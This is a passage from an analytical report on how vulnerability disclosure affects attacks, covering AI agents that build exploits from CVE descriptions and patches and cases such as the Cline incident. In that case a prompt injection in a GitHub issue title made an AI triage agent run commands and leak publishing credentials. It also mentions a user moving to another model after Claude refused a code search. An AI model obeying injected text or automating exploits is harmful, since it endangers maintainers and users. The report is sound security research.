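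The measurements are still useful despite these problems. A rise of several orders of magnitude can remain clear even when the dates are quite unreliable, and a comparison between two groups can remain valid if their dates are wrong in the same way. A change in a global mean from −1 day to −7 days is much less reliable.

### The surge of reports in 2026

The number of published flaws rose fast enough in 2026 to provide a rough test of how more publicity affects attacks. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, September 2026) found that AI was changing both the pace of discovery and the kinds of flaws found. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on the analysis. Attackers used 141 newly disclosed flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of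 2025.

Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that exploited flaws rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 in 2026, and zero-days rose from eight to 11. Subtracting the zero-days leaves about 2.5 n-days a month in 2025 and seven in 2026. N-days, the kind of attack that a public report could plausibly help, nearly tripled and account for more than half of the total increase.

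Google's analysts suggest that attackers may find it easier to have AI tools analyse patches, announcements and demonstration code than to search for new flaws. One of their examples is a flaw in BeyondTrust's software that an AI research agent discovered. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week. The attacks came as quickly as one would expect if the attackers had used AI, but this does not show that they did.

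Other causes could produce the same totals. When makers publish twice as many flaws, attackers may find more that suit them. Better detection would also raise the count, and a few busy weeks could noticeably change an average as small as 2.5 a month. Disclosures, AI tools and attacks all rose in 2026, so the totals alone can't separate their effects.

Mosk had a better opportunity to do so. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. The twelve launch partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco, and IBM joined in May. These 13 organisations could search their own code with the model, while attackers and most other companies had only weaker ones. If publishing more flaws helps attackers, the products of these 13 should have been attacked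 more.

Mosk compared them with 267 Chinese companies, from October 2025 to September 2026. Anthropic had barred companies under Chinese control from all its models since September 2025, so none of the 267 could join the project. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first, assuming that the two would otherwise have moved in proportion. On that measure, disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by about 120%, or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm each month above an earlier average of 29. The increase included serious flaws and ones that attackers could use over the internet without a password.

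After that, the share of flaws that attackers used fell. Mosk repeated the comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms and stopped in May 2026 because some of those firms may have gained access to the model in June. The table gives the change in percentage points, with the Glasswing firms' earlier rate in brackets.

| Attackers used the flaw | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
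|---|---|---|
| Within one month of publication | −0.92 (from 1.42%) | −0.61 (from 1.64%), may be chance |
| Within three months | −0.78 (from 1.73%), may be chance | −1.24 (from 1.89%) |
| Before or on the day of publication | −0.85 (from 1.20%) | −0.87 (from 1.42%) |

The share of published flaws that attackers use can fall without any drop in attacks. Before the project, the 13 firms together published about 380 flaws a month, and attackers used roughly 6.5 of them within three months, or 1.7%. If the firms publish 630 and attackers still use 6.5, the share drops to 1.0% but nobody is safer. The actual results were close to this example. The number of exploited flaws did not change measurably compared with the 26 large firms, so the share fell because the firms published more flaws. The extra flaws were mostly ones that attackers had not been using, and publishing them does not seem to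 have drawn attackers in.

The extra flaws appeared about as dangerous as earlier ones, according to the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a public system that estimates the chance that attackers will use a given flaw in the next 30 days. The number of flaws with public exploit code also grew by about two thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms, roughly in step with disclosures, but attacks did not keep pace. Mosk takes this as a sign that attackers have limited capacity and pick the flaws that promise the best return. If so, when many flaws are published in the same month, an attack using one more flaw may replace another attack instead of adding to the total.

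The Chinese firms are a convenient comparison because they could not get the model, but they differ from the Glasswing firms in several ways that give reason for caution about this result. The larger Chinese firms each published about five flaws a month, compared with 29 for the Glasswing firms. Chinese law requires makers to report flaws to a ministry within two days and forbids researchers to publish details before a fix exists. Most importantly, public evidence of attacks on Chinese products arrives a median of 175 days after publication, while for Glasswing products it typically arrives on the day of publication. In the main comparison period, only eight Chinese flaws had known attacks within three months, compared with 59 for the Glasswing firms, so the result could change a lot if investigators noticed three more Chinese cases.

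The 26 large firms are a better match for studying attacks, since investigators detect attacks on their products about as quickly as attacks on the participants' products. But comparing against them gives a much smaller rise in disclosures, about 40% from October 2025 to May 2026, partly because that period ends before the steepest increase. Anthropic also chose the participants, selecting makers of software on which much of the economy depends. Mosk calls the fall in the share of exploited flaws "suggestive rather than established". The finding that the number of exploited flaws did not change is even less certain, because the data can rule out a doubling of attacks on these firms but not a moderate rise or fall.

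The study's dates have the weakness that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy describe, because Mosk takes them from the same kind of catalogue. This matters less here than in a global average, at least for the comparison with the large non-Chinese firms, because slow listings would delay the dates in both groups.

Mosk's unchanged count of attacks can be consistent with Google's finding that the monthly average of exploited flaws was about 70% higher in the first eight months of 2026 than in 2025, because the two cover different companies and periods. Google covers every maker, up to August, and many of the year's disclosures came from a handful of companies such as Oracle and the router maker Totolink. Mosk's count covers 13 firms, mainly in the first months after the launch. Attacks could easily have increased on software whose makers fix flaws slowly, or whose users rarely install the fixes, while staying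 level for the Glasswing firms.

The Glasswing firms found many of the flaws themselves and usually published each one together with its fix. Mosk found no sign that the increase in new flaws slowed repairs, and the median time for Linux distributions to ship a fix stayed at one day. These conditions are close to the best case for publication. The result is evidence that makers can publish many more repaired flaws without a large rise in attacks, at least for a few months and while attackers lack an equally good model. It is weak evidence about flaws published before a fix exists. Within a month of the launch, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, most of which they had not yet disclosed. Nobody knows whether repairs will keep up as those flaws are disclosed.

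### What the figures can say about AI products

Almost none of these data are specific to AI products. The 13 Glasswing firms include Anthropic, NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft, but most of their recorded flaws are in operating systems, browsers and network equipment. One can therefore only infer which findings should carry over to AI products, and the answer depends on which part of the product has failed.

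Flaws in the ordinary software around a model should attract attacks much as flaws in other software do. Suppose hundreds of other companies also install the email component that mislabels attachments at the invented travel company. The flaw would probably receive a CVE identifier, and the base rate suggests that the chance of anyone recording an attack on it is perhaps one or two in a hundred. The chance should be higher for a component that can trigger refunds and that anyone can reach by email, since attackers choose easy and profitable flaws. If attacks come, a good share may arrive in the first weeks after the patch, from people who learned of the flaw through the patch or the announcement.

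Those late attacks depend on users who haven't installed the fix. A company that runs an assistant on its own servers can fix it before publishing anything, so it should mostly avoid the wave of attacks that Arora, Nandkumar and Telang saw after patches. Coding assistants and other AI tools that people install on their own computers lack this protection.

The statistics hardly apply to weaknesses in the model itself. Calculating a mean time to exploit requires a patch date, and a model that still obeys a hidden instruction one time in fifty after retraining has no single day on which the flaw disappeared. Researchers could track how often an attack succeeds each month, but the catalogues don't record that. They also don't list weaknesses in a company's procedures, such as leaving refunds unchecked at night.

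Attacks of this kind are also harder to detect. A honeypot or an antivirus program recognises a known malicious file or an odd pattern of network traffic, but a prompt injection may be a polite email. If investigators missed most attacks before publication and started looking only after someone described the trick, they would measure a jump even if attackers had changed nothing. They could also miss a real increase, because attacks that nobody recognises would leave the count at zero before and after.

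Attackers ignore most of the software flaws they could use, perhaps because their capacity is limited. This is the finding most likely to carry over to reports of AI failures. But that limit depends on the attackers and tools of 2026, and it could loosen if AI agents take over turning reports into attacks.

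## Experiments on how much detail an AI agent needs to build an attack

Records of real attacks show roughly when attackers used a flaw, but seldom what they had read first. In an experiment, researchers can control what information the attacker gets. They can have an AI agent attack the same flaw with no information, with a short description or with the patch, and count how often it succeeds in each condition. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and act on the results. Unlike a human hacker, it can repeat a task with no memory of the earlier attempt, so researchers can reuse each flaw in every condition.

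### Fifteen flaws in 2024

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, collected 15 published flaws in open-source software, many of them in websites and Python packages. They set up isolated copies of the vulnerable software and gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 access to each one, along with the flaw's CVE description. The agent could browse, search the web, use a command line and run code, and had five tries at each flaw.

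Given a description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 at least once, or 87%. Individual attempts succeeded 40% of the time. GPT-3.5, eight open-source models and two widely used scanning programs exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one of the 15, or 7%.

The sample is small, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 13 successes to one. The gap may still exaggerate how much a typical description helps. The researchers dropped flaws they could not reproduce, in some cases because the CVE description was too vague, so the remaining flaws probably had better descriptions than usual. The agent could also search the web, where a description makes a good search query, so some of its successes may have come partly from other pages about the same flaw.

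Without the description, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five cases, but it could exploit only one of them. So the description seems to have helped the agent build attacks as well as choose a target. Each try cost $3.52 on average, or $8.80 per success. Fang and colleagues estimated that a human expert would cost about $25 per flaw.

A CVE description normally gives the cause of a flaw (level 3) but not a working recipe for exploiting it (level 4). Turning the first into the second used to take a skilled person, but in this experiment a 91-line program did it for most of the flaws. Fang and colleagues compared level 3 only with no information at all, so their result can't show how much a vaguer report would help an attacker.

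### What each extra detail adds

Later experiments used more flaws and more intermediate steps. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. The agent only had to produce an input that crashed the old version of a program but not the repaired one. Such an input shows that the agent reached the flaw, but it isn't yet an attack.

An agent running GPT-4.1 reached the target flaw in 3.5% of cases when it had only the source code, and in about 9% when it also had a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. Telling it where in the code the crash occurred raised the rate further, and so did giving it the patch. GPT-5, the best model in the study, reached the flaw in 22% of cases when given a description.

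These figures understate what an attacker can do without a hint, because an agent scored zero if it found a different flaw from the one the researchers had chosen, while an attacker could use any flaw that works. The increase from 3.5% to 9% therefore partly measures how well a description steers the agent towards the chosen flaw. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) adds that a misleading description can send the agent after the wrong flaw, and that a crash which disappears in the repaired version may not come from the target flaw.

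*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, all of which security researchers had shown to be exploitable. The agent received the code and the patch, including the developer's note explaining the change. Running GPT-5.1 Codex Max, it reproduced 56 of the flaws, taking an average of 19 minutes and costing an average of $4 per flaw. With repeated runs the total rose to 64. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report. Linux fixes often take dozens of days to reach the versions people use, far longer than the agent's average of 19 minutes.

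Pu and colleagues also sorted the developers' notes by how much they gave away:

- 13 notes did not mention a flaw that anyone could trigger. The agent reproduced 6 of these flaws (46%).
- 79 notes admitted the flaw but gave no steps. It reproduced 44 (56%).
- 8 notes listed the steps. It reproduced 6 (75%).

Eight flaws are too few to prove much, and developers may write fuller notes about simpler flaws. Pu and colleagues therefore ran all 100 flaws again without the notes. Success fell from 56% to 39%, with no change among the 13 flaws whose notes had said nothing useful. Leaving details out of the note therefore makes attacks harder to build, but the developer still publishes the code change, which was often all the agent needed. Patches can also mislead the agent. In one case, the note and the code both pointed to one kind of object while the damage occurred in a related one, and the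 agent failed in every configuration.

Many companies release only compiled programs, which are much harder to read than source code. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether withholding source code protects them. For each of 100 past flaws, agents received the old program and the patched one, with no source code and no description of the flaw. The agents had to find the flaw and then use it to read a secret file on a separate machine running the old version.

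The strongest agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6, reached 88 of the flaws and completed an attack on 20. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 85 and completed 6, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached 64 and completed none. GPT-5.6 cost about $28 and took two hours per flaw, or roughly $140 and 11 hours per working attack. The researchers had special access with safeguards switched off, so the models would probably refuse ordinary customers who tried this.

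Wijayadi and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on 20 of the flaws without giving it the patched program. The table compares the result with those of the earlier experiments. "Reached" means the agent triggered the flaw, and "exploited" means it carried out an attack.

| Experiment | What the agent had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, 15 flaws | No description | 7% exploited |
| | CVE description | 87% exploited |
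| Wang and colleagues, 1,507 flaws | Source code | 3.5% reached |
| | Source code and description | About 9% reached |
| Pu and colleagues, 100 flaws | Source code and patch, no note | 39% reached |
| | Source code, patch and developer's note | 56% reached |
| Wijayadi and colleagues, 20 flaws | Old compiled program only | 55% reached, 10% exploited |
| | Old and patched programs | 90% reached, 25% exploited |

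The last comparison is the fairest to an attacker who has no report, because the agent got credit for an attack through any flaw in the old program. The agent completed five attacks with the patch and only two without it, a difference that could be luck. Attempts also cost less with the patch. Dividing the average cost by the success rate gives about $126 per working attack with the patch and $366 without it.

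Adding a written description to the patch made little difference. On 50 flaws, GPT-5.6 completed 12 attacks without descriptions and 10 with them, while Kimi K3 completed one more with descriptions than without. The agents could presumably already tell from the patch where the flaw was and why it existed. For an attacker with a good agent, a patch is a level 3 failure report, regardless of what the maker writes about it.

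A patch can also lead an agent to look for flaws other than the one it repairs. In 17 of the 26 successful attacks, differences between the two programs led the agent directly to the flaw it used. In four others, GPT-5.6 judged the patched flaw too weak for an attack and looked for a better one in the same program.

Ordinary defences still help a lot. Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had successfully attacked, adding standard compiler protections, and it then succeeded against only two. Some of that drop is due to chance and technical failures, since the agent doesn't always succeed even against an unchanged program.

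All these agents could run the target software on their own machines as often as they liked. An attacker could do the same with the email component that the invented travel company uses, since anyone can download it and compare version 3.2 with the next release. But the assistant itself runs on the company's servers, so an outsider has no old and new copies to compare, and every test is a live request that the company can log.

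### Ten minutes after a public fix

None of these experiments tested the vaguest kind of report. The main evidence on that comes from the programmer Schneier quoted, who maintains cohttp, a library for building web servers in the OCaml programming language. Madhavapeddy (2026) describes the case in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*.

In August 2026 a private report reached Madhavapeddy through a Slack channel and the trading firm Jane Street. Someone using Anthropic's model Claude Fable had found a path traversal flaw, which lets visitors request files outside a site's public folder. Before studying the details, Madhavapeddy asked Claude to search the affected code for that general kind of flaw. Claude refused because Madhavapeddy was not part of Project Glasswing. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, did the search and found several related flaws. Madhavapeddy's agent also produced an exploit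 that worked against a local test server in under a minute.

After discussing possible fixes with the person who reported the flaw, Madhavapeddy posted a change in public, without drawing attention to it, so that other developers could review it. Review normally takes a few days, with a release in a week or two. About ten minutes after the change was posted, Madhavapeddy's website began receiving requests that matched the flaw. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated programs were watching public code for security fixes, and released the repaired version on 22 August. The software developer Simon Willison, whose comment Schneier reposted, took the episode as a sign that open-source embargoes need replacing.

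The agent's exploit is the better-supported half of this account, since Madhavapeddy watched it work. But the hint gave the agent more than a rumour that cohttp had a security problem would have. It named the kind of flaw and the code that contained it, which is level 2 and part of level 3. The test also had no comparison, and an agent that found several related flaws so easily might have found this one if Madhavapeddy had simply asked it to look for security problems. Madhavapeddy cites the 87% and 7% from Fang and colleagues in support, but their agent had full descriptions, so those figures are little evidence of what an agent can do with a rumour.

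The probes in the server log are harder to interpret. Ten minutes is suspiciously quick, and Madhavapeddy's website was an obvious place to try because its owner maintains the library. But automated scanners constantly send such requests to websites, whatever software the sites run. Showing that the fix caused these probes would require a count of similar requests in the days before the fix, and preferably logs from other sites that use cohttp. Somebody else may also have found the flaw independently, since a widely available model had already found it once.

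Even if the proposed fix did cause the probes, they would be evidence about patches, not rumours, because anyone reading the fix could see which code was wrong and how the developer meant to correct it. The episode is therefore consistent with the experiments on patches, and it suggests that attackers may react within minutes. The claim that a rumour is enough depends on one test by one person who already knew where to look.

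### Attackers with the same tools

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, has better evidence that attackers have automated this work. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes the main case. Analysts found a program called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed. The program used several language models to compare the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement. When it identified a likely flaw, it wrote an exploit and ran it with no human involved. Two months earlier, the group had reported seeing no fully autonomous attack systems in use against real targets.

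The same server held data stolen from victims and tools for guessing passwords. The operator seems to have been most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Some or all of the victims may have been compromised by password guessing, so the discovery shows that somebody built and used such a system, but not how often it succeeded. The success rates reported by Pu and colleagues and by Wijayadi and colleagues can't be used to estimate this, because they come from other kinds of software.

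The report's second example involves two flaws in PaperCut, software that manages office printers. Attackers were already using them together in late August, before the flaws became public. Within a day of disclosure, the security company Huntress and other researchers had used language models to produce working exploits. Four days after disclosure, the security company GreyNoise recorded a campaign against hundreds of organisations, and believes language models helped write the exploits.

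As with the SAP and SharePoint flaws, the first attackers did not need the announcement, but later ones may have. The researchers' one-day result shows that the announcement and the software were enough for a skilled person with a model. Nobody has shown that an unskilled person could do the same. For now, Google's analysts expect defenders to catch fully autonomous tools more easily than careful intruders, because the tools leave obvious traces.

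### Agents that start with nothing

Agents can also find flaws that nobody has reported, which makes public reports matter a little less. Wang and colleagues' agents found 34 previously unknown flaws in 2025, 25 of them in an open search of 431 projects and nine by accident while trying to reproduce something else. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) describes a test in which agents learn only the type of flaw and which files to examine, and it records two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Google paid $20,000 for one of them. Attackers do this too. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attack on an unknown flaw that the company believes somebody developed with AI. The attackers had planned to use it widely, and Google may have stopped them by finding it first.

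*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) reports the largest of these searches. Agents examined a December 2025 version of the core of Windows without a reported flaw to guide them. They found 125 distinct flaws that still crashed the September 2026 version, so Microsoft had not yet fixed them. An attacker with those agents would not need to wait for a report.

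But the same agents missed most of the flaws that other people had found. They found 58 of the 228 known flaws that Microsoft had fixed in that code between January and September 2026. The owner of these agents would still have learned something new from public reports on the other 170. As in Echo's test, the models mostly found different flaws, and only 16 of the 125 new flaws were found by more than one model.

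Most of these discoveries were only crashes. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) warns against treating a suspected flaw, evidence of its impact and a working attack as interchangeable. In Wijayadi and colleagues' experiment, the best agent reached four times as many flaws as it could exploit. A report confirms that a flaw is real and sometimes shows which flaws are worth the effort of exploiting. A patch also gives a model a limited amount of material to study, which is why Google's analysts think attackers may prefer known flaws.

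How much a report helps an attacker therefore depends on how well the attacker's agent does without it. In 2024, GPT-4 was 13 times as likely to succeed with a description as without one. In Wijayadi and colleagues' small comparison in 2026, GPT-5.6 was two and a half times as likely to succeed with a patch as without one. The tests differ too much to establish a trend, but the ratio should shrink as agents get better at searching for flaws on their own. It should shrink fastest for software like Windows, which many people search for flaws.

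Even in Windows, knowing where to look can help. All six of the other models read the function behind one of the newly found flaws early in their search, but none reported the flaw. A bug report naming that function would have given them a reason to read it again.

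## Attacks on AI products that followed a public report

A few cases from 2026 show what real attackers did after somebody exposed a weakness in an AI product or in the software around one. The best documented is the attack on Cline, an open-source coding assistant with five million installations, according to its makers. Somebody very probably stole the credentials used in the attack before a researcher published an account of the flaw, although people often describe the case as publication followed by attack.

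### From private report to tampered release

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up an AI agent to sort the bug reports on the project's GitHub page. The agent used Anthropic's model Claude. Its instructions included the title of each new report, and it could run commands on the machine it ran on. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore write a title that made the agent run a program of their choosing.

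Adnan Khan, the security researcher who reported the flaw, explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that the agent had no credentials for publishing Cline, but it shared temporary storage with an automatic job that built a test version of Cline every night. An attacker could leave tampered files in that storage for the nightly job to use. The nightly job's publishing credentials also worked for the version that ordinary users install.

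Only the first step involved AI, and none of the steps were new. The security company Aikido had already described the same kind of misconfiguration in other projects, and Khan's open-source tool automated the step that used the shared storage.

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's confidential form and by email to Cline's security address, but nobody replied. Khan wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January and to the chief executive on 18 January, and another researcher raised the matter in Cline's Discord chat. A last email on 7 February received only a ticket number. On 9 February, 39 days after the private report, Khan published the whole chain, including an example of a title that worked. Cline's developers removed the vulnerable agent about 30 minutes later.

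Cline also began replacing its publishing credentials. On 10 February somebody wrote anonymously to Khan, claiming to hold working credentials for Cline on two software registries, and Khan passed the message on to Cline. Cline replied on 11 February that it had replaced all its publishing credentials, and that it had checked every release since 21 December and found none unauthorised. But somebody at Cline had deleted the wrong token (a password that a program uses), and the stolen one still worked.

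At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an unknown person used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript software. According to Cline's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the release differed from the genuine one only in that installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that runs on the user's own computer. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the tampered one as withdrawn at 11:30, about eight hours after its release.

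The security company StepSecurity noticed the release within 14 minutes because somebody had published it by hand instead of through Cline's usual automatic process. StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads (Likhith, 2026, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*). Probably far fewer people were affected, since automated systems download packages too. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. It also quoted a researcher at Endor Labs, another security company, who rated the impact as low because the installation did not start OpenClaw's background service. Cline's extension for code editors was unaffected.

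### When the theft happened

Cline removed the flaw on 9 February, before the tampered release, so whoever published that release needed a token that somebody had taken earlier. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) instead gives the common version, in which an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan published. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) dates the release but not the theft, so it could easily give a reader the same impression.

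Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, established the order of events from a public archive of GitHub activity. The archive had kept a bug report that had disappeared from Cline's page. An account whose name imitated one of GitHub's own accounts filed the report at 03:51 UTC on 28 January, twelve days before Khan's post, with a prompt injection in the title. Within about five minutes the account closed the report and changed the title to "user error". It opened and closed more test reports until 31 January.

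Khan's evidence fits these dates. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly job failed in an unusual way that Khan's tool is known to cause when it malfunctions. Neither source records when the token left Cline's systems, but it was most likely during that week.

The attacker almost certainly copied Khan. Khan had tested the attack on a copy of the project to avoid touching the real one, and told Bargury that "my test repo was public until recently". From 2 January, anyone could read the test reports in that copy, including the injections. The attacker's title asked the agent to install a fake helper program with the same name as the one in Khan's tests. Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* quotes Khan's later confirmation that a "different actor found my PoC on my test repository" and used it to obtain the publishing credentials.

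So a public text helped the attacker, though not the famous one. Khan had not announced the test copy and presumably thought of it as a workspace. But it publicly showed how to make an AI system go wrong, in enough detail to repeat, which puts it at level 4. Bargury thinks the attacker found it by watching Khan's activity on GitHub. If so, this is unusually direct evidence that an attacker used public traces for reconnaissance, while Khan was still trying to keep the flaw private.

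The attack would quite possibly have happened without the test copy. The day before, the same account had attacked a public repository belonging to the software company New Relic, using a different trick on a similar automatic process. Bargury found three actors trying that kind of flaw there. Cline's configuration was public, and Aikido had described the pattern to look for, so somebody hunting for such flaws could have reached Cline unaided, though perhaps later. But this attacker switched to prompt injection only at Cline, using Khan's material, so the copy probably saved at least some work.

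It is less certain that the thief also published the tampered release. The published evidence ties the account to the January injection but not directly to the February release. Bargury says with high confidence that the thief and the publisher were the same person, and takes the harmless payload and the New Relic episode as signs of a bug hunter making a point. Khan writes only that it was "presumably" the same actor.

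### What Khan's post changed

The post very probably prompted the fix. Cline ignored private messages for 39 days, then acted within half an hour of publication, and it conceded in a letter to Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable". Cline might eventually have noticed the odd failures in its nightly job, but it had not acted on them by 9 February. A private report would have worked as well if Cline had dealt with it. Willison (2026) blames the attack on Cline's slow handling of the report, and the dates support this. Cline had almost four weeks between Khan's report and the injection on 28 January, and a fix during that time would have prevented the theft.

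The post may have influenced what the thief did with the token, though it cannot have caused the theft. The token seems to have gone unused for about two weeks. The day after Khan published, somebody wrote to say that the credentials still worked, and a week later somebody used one. The thief may have wanted to show that Cline's assurances were wrong, or feared that Cline would soon cancel the token. The release might also have happened without the post.

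The post also led Cline to revoke most of the credentials the thief might have held. The anonymous writer claimed to have credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, a registry for code-editor extensions. Cline's correction of 17 February mentions only the npm token, so the others had apparently stopped working by 11 February. If Khan had stayed silent, a thief with all the credentials could have tampered with the editor extension, which updates itself on many developers' machines. The post probably reduced the harm overall, even if it also prompted the release.

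Multiplying the attack rate by the exposure window does not account for credentials stolen before a flaw is fixed. Khan's post shortened the flaw's exposure window to half an hour, but an attacker had already used the flaw to steal credentials, and Cline remained exposed until it revoked the right token.

### Langflow and Marimo

In two other cases the first recorded attack did come after publication, and within hours. Both involved ordinary software flaws, not a model's behaviour.

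Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen. On 17 March 2026, an advisory on GitHub described a flaw that let anyone run code on an exposed Langflow server without logging in. The security company Sysdig set up decoy servers within hours, and its *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports the first attack about 20 hours after the advisory. No exploit was public at that point. The advisory's account of where the flaw was and why it was dangerous (level 3) was enough for attackers.

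Sysdig recorded attacks from six internet addresses in the first 48 hours. Four sent an identical test within 35 minutes of each other, so they probably belonged to one operator. The other two sent data to the same server and may also have belonged to a single operator. About a day after the advisory, one attacker was copying the decoy's passwords and keys.

Marimo is a notebook program in which data scientists write and run Python code. It is an AI product only in a loose sense, but its servers often contain the same valuable credentials. One of its connections lacked a login check, so anyone who opened it got a full command line. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) reports that the first attack came 9 hours and 41 minutes after the 8 April advisory, again with no public exploit. The attacker ran a short scripted test, then explored by hand and took the decoy's fake cloud credentials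 in under three minutes. Over the first 12 hours, another 125 IP addresses scanned or probed the decoys, but none of them used the flaw.

The timing suggests that the advisories caused these attacks. The evidence is stronger for Langflow because some of the requests were labeled with the flaw's CVE number, so whoever prepared them had evidently seen the public record. The Marimo requests had no such label. Sysdig also switched on its decoys only after the advisory appeared, so it could not distinguish someone who had been using the flaw for weeks from someone who had read about it that evening. Still, Sysdig had no sign of earlier attacks, and it would be quite a coincidence for someone to find the flaw independently on the same night.

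The Marimo attack is poor evidence for Sysdig's further inference that attackers are using AI to turn advisories into exploits. Exploiting the flaw took a single connection, and a competent person could work out how from the advisory in minutes. Sysdig's analysts also judged that the attacker was typing by hand. The inference may still be true in general, as Google's discovery of the exploit_agent program suggests.

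Vaguer advisories might have slowed these attackers a little. But Marimo's repaired code was also public, and anyone comparing it with the old version could have seen the missing login check. The details that let somebody attack the decoys overnight also let owners who could not update at once know which connection to block that evening. Few owners are that quick, though, and Sysdig puts the median time for organisations to install patches at about 20 days.

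### AI flaws that drew little or no attack

Attackers showed much less interest in a later Langflow flaw, even though it scored 9.9 out of 10 for severity, against 9.3 for the one they used within 20 hours, and its advisory included an example request that demonstrated it. Clark (2026), in *Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255*, knew of no attack until 25 June, when an operator tried the flaw on a server that Sysdig was watching. By then attackers had used the 9.3 flaw thousands of times.

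The 9.9 flaw let a logged-in user run another user's AI workflow with that user's credentials, which is serious on a service that many customers share. On a single company's own server, it gives an attacker nothing that the 9.3 flaw doesn't and requires an identifier that nobody can guess. The operator on 25 June got identifiers from a list that Langflow exposed, sent two requests, and then returned to the 9.3 flaw for about four rounds of attacks.

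That choice fits Mosk's suggestion about attackers' limited capacity. As with the Fortinet firewall, the difficulty of the attack mattered more than the amount of published detail. A level 4 report on a flaw that was hard to exploit drew less attention than a level 3 report on an easy one, because the instructions missing from the level 3 report were trivial to write.

The two requests are also the closest thing in these decoy records to an attack on a model. The operator simply asked other people's workflows for their secret keys, hoping that the model would reveal them. Clark found no sign that a language model was directing the operator, whose script tried about five times to fetch a program from an unresponsive server. Everything else in the records was aimed at the software around the models. The attackers wanted passwords, keys to AI and cloud services, and machines to install their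 own programs on. The records are therefore useful for studying exposed AI servers as computers, but they contain very little about prompt injection.

The best contrast with Cline is a publicised weakness in the behaviour of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. In June 2026, researchers at 0DIN, a Mozilla security team, showed that Claude Code could give an attacker control of a developer's computer while trying to set up a project that contained no malicious code. The harmful command was stored elsewhere on the internet, and Claude Code ran it while trying to fix an error. The demonstration reached the mainstream technology press, including TechRadar, which covered it in July in *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection* (Udinmwen, 2026). ThreatCluster (2026), a service that summarises security news, noted that nobody had reported a real attack.

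The two cases differ in ways that could explain this. Cline's agent processed text from any stranger and had an indirect route to publishing credentials, so an attacker could begin at once and knew what a successful attack could yield. 0DIN's method requires persuading a developer to open a particular project with the assistant, and criminals have simpler ways to reach developers. Khan's test copy also pointed to one live target, while 0DIN described a general technique for which attackers would have to find their own victims.

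But attackers may have used the technique without anyone noticing. ThreatCluster points out that scanners and human reviewers have almost nothing to find in a project with no malicious code. Attackers may also have exploited the 9.9 Langflow flaw unnoticed. Clark observes that an attack through it looks like a normal request with the wrong identifier.

### What case reports leave out

The Cline theft could easily have stayed hidden. Cline's audit on 11 February looked for false releases and found none, because nobody had published one yet. The incriminating bug report had disappeared from the project's page and survived only because an independent archive copies public activity on GitHub. If the thief had sold or kept the token, the theft might never have been discovered. Most companies' AI assistants have no public archive of their activity.

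Reports that lead to no attack are even less likely to become case reports. Clark described the 9.9 flaw in detail only after somebody had used it. Attackers ignore most published flaws, so the Langflow and Marimo cases show how fast attackers can be when a flaw is easy to exploit and the servers are exposed, but not how often this happens. Sysdig presents both as part of an accelerating trend, but it chose to write about them because the attacks were fast.

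Many of the observers also have a commercial interest. Sysdig's articles recommend the kind of monitoring the company offers, StepSecurity's article describes the company's products at length, and Snyk discloses a partnership with Cline. There is little reason to doubt the times and addresses in their logs, which other companies can compare with their own, but their interpretations deserve more caution. For example, StepSecurity called OpenClaw an exceptionally valuable foothold for an attacker, while Endor Labs, also a security company, thought the overall impact was low.

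Several accounts of one case may also come from a single observer. The US government added the Marimo flaw to its list of exploited flaws on 23 April, two weeks after the first attack on Sysdig's decoys. GCVE's *CVE-2026-39987* (2026) includes that listing and links to Sysdig's article. The listing may rest on other evidence as well, but readers cannot assume from the listing and the article that two parties saw attacks independently.

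## Model weaknesses shared on user forums

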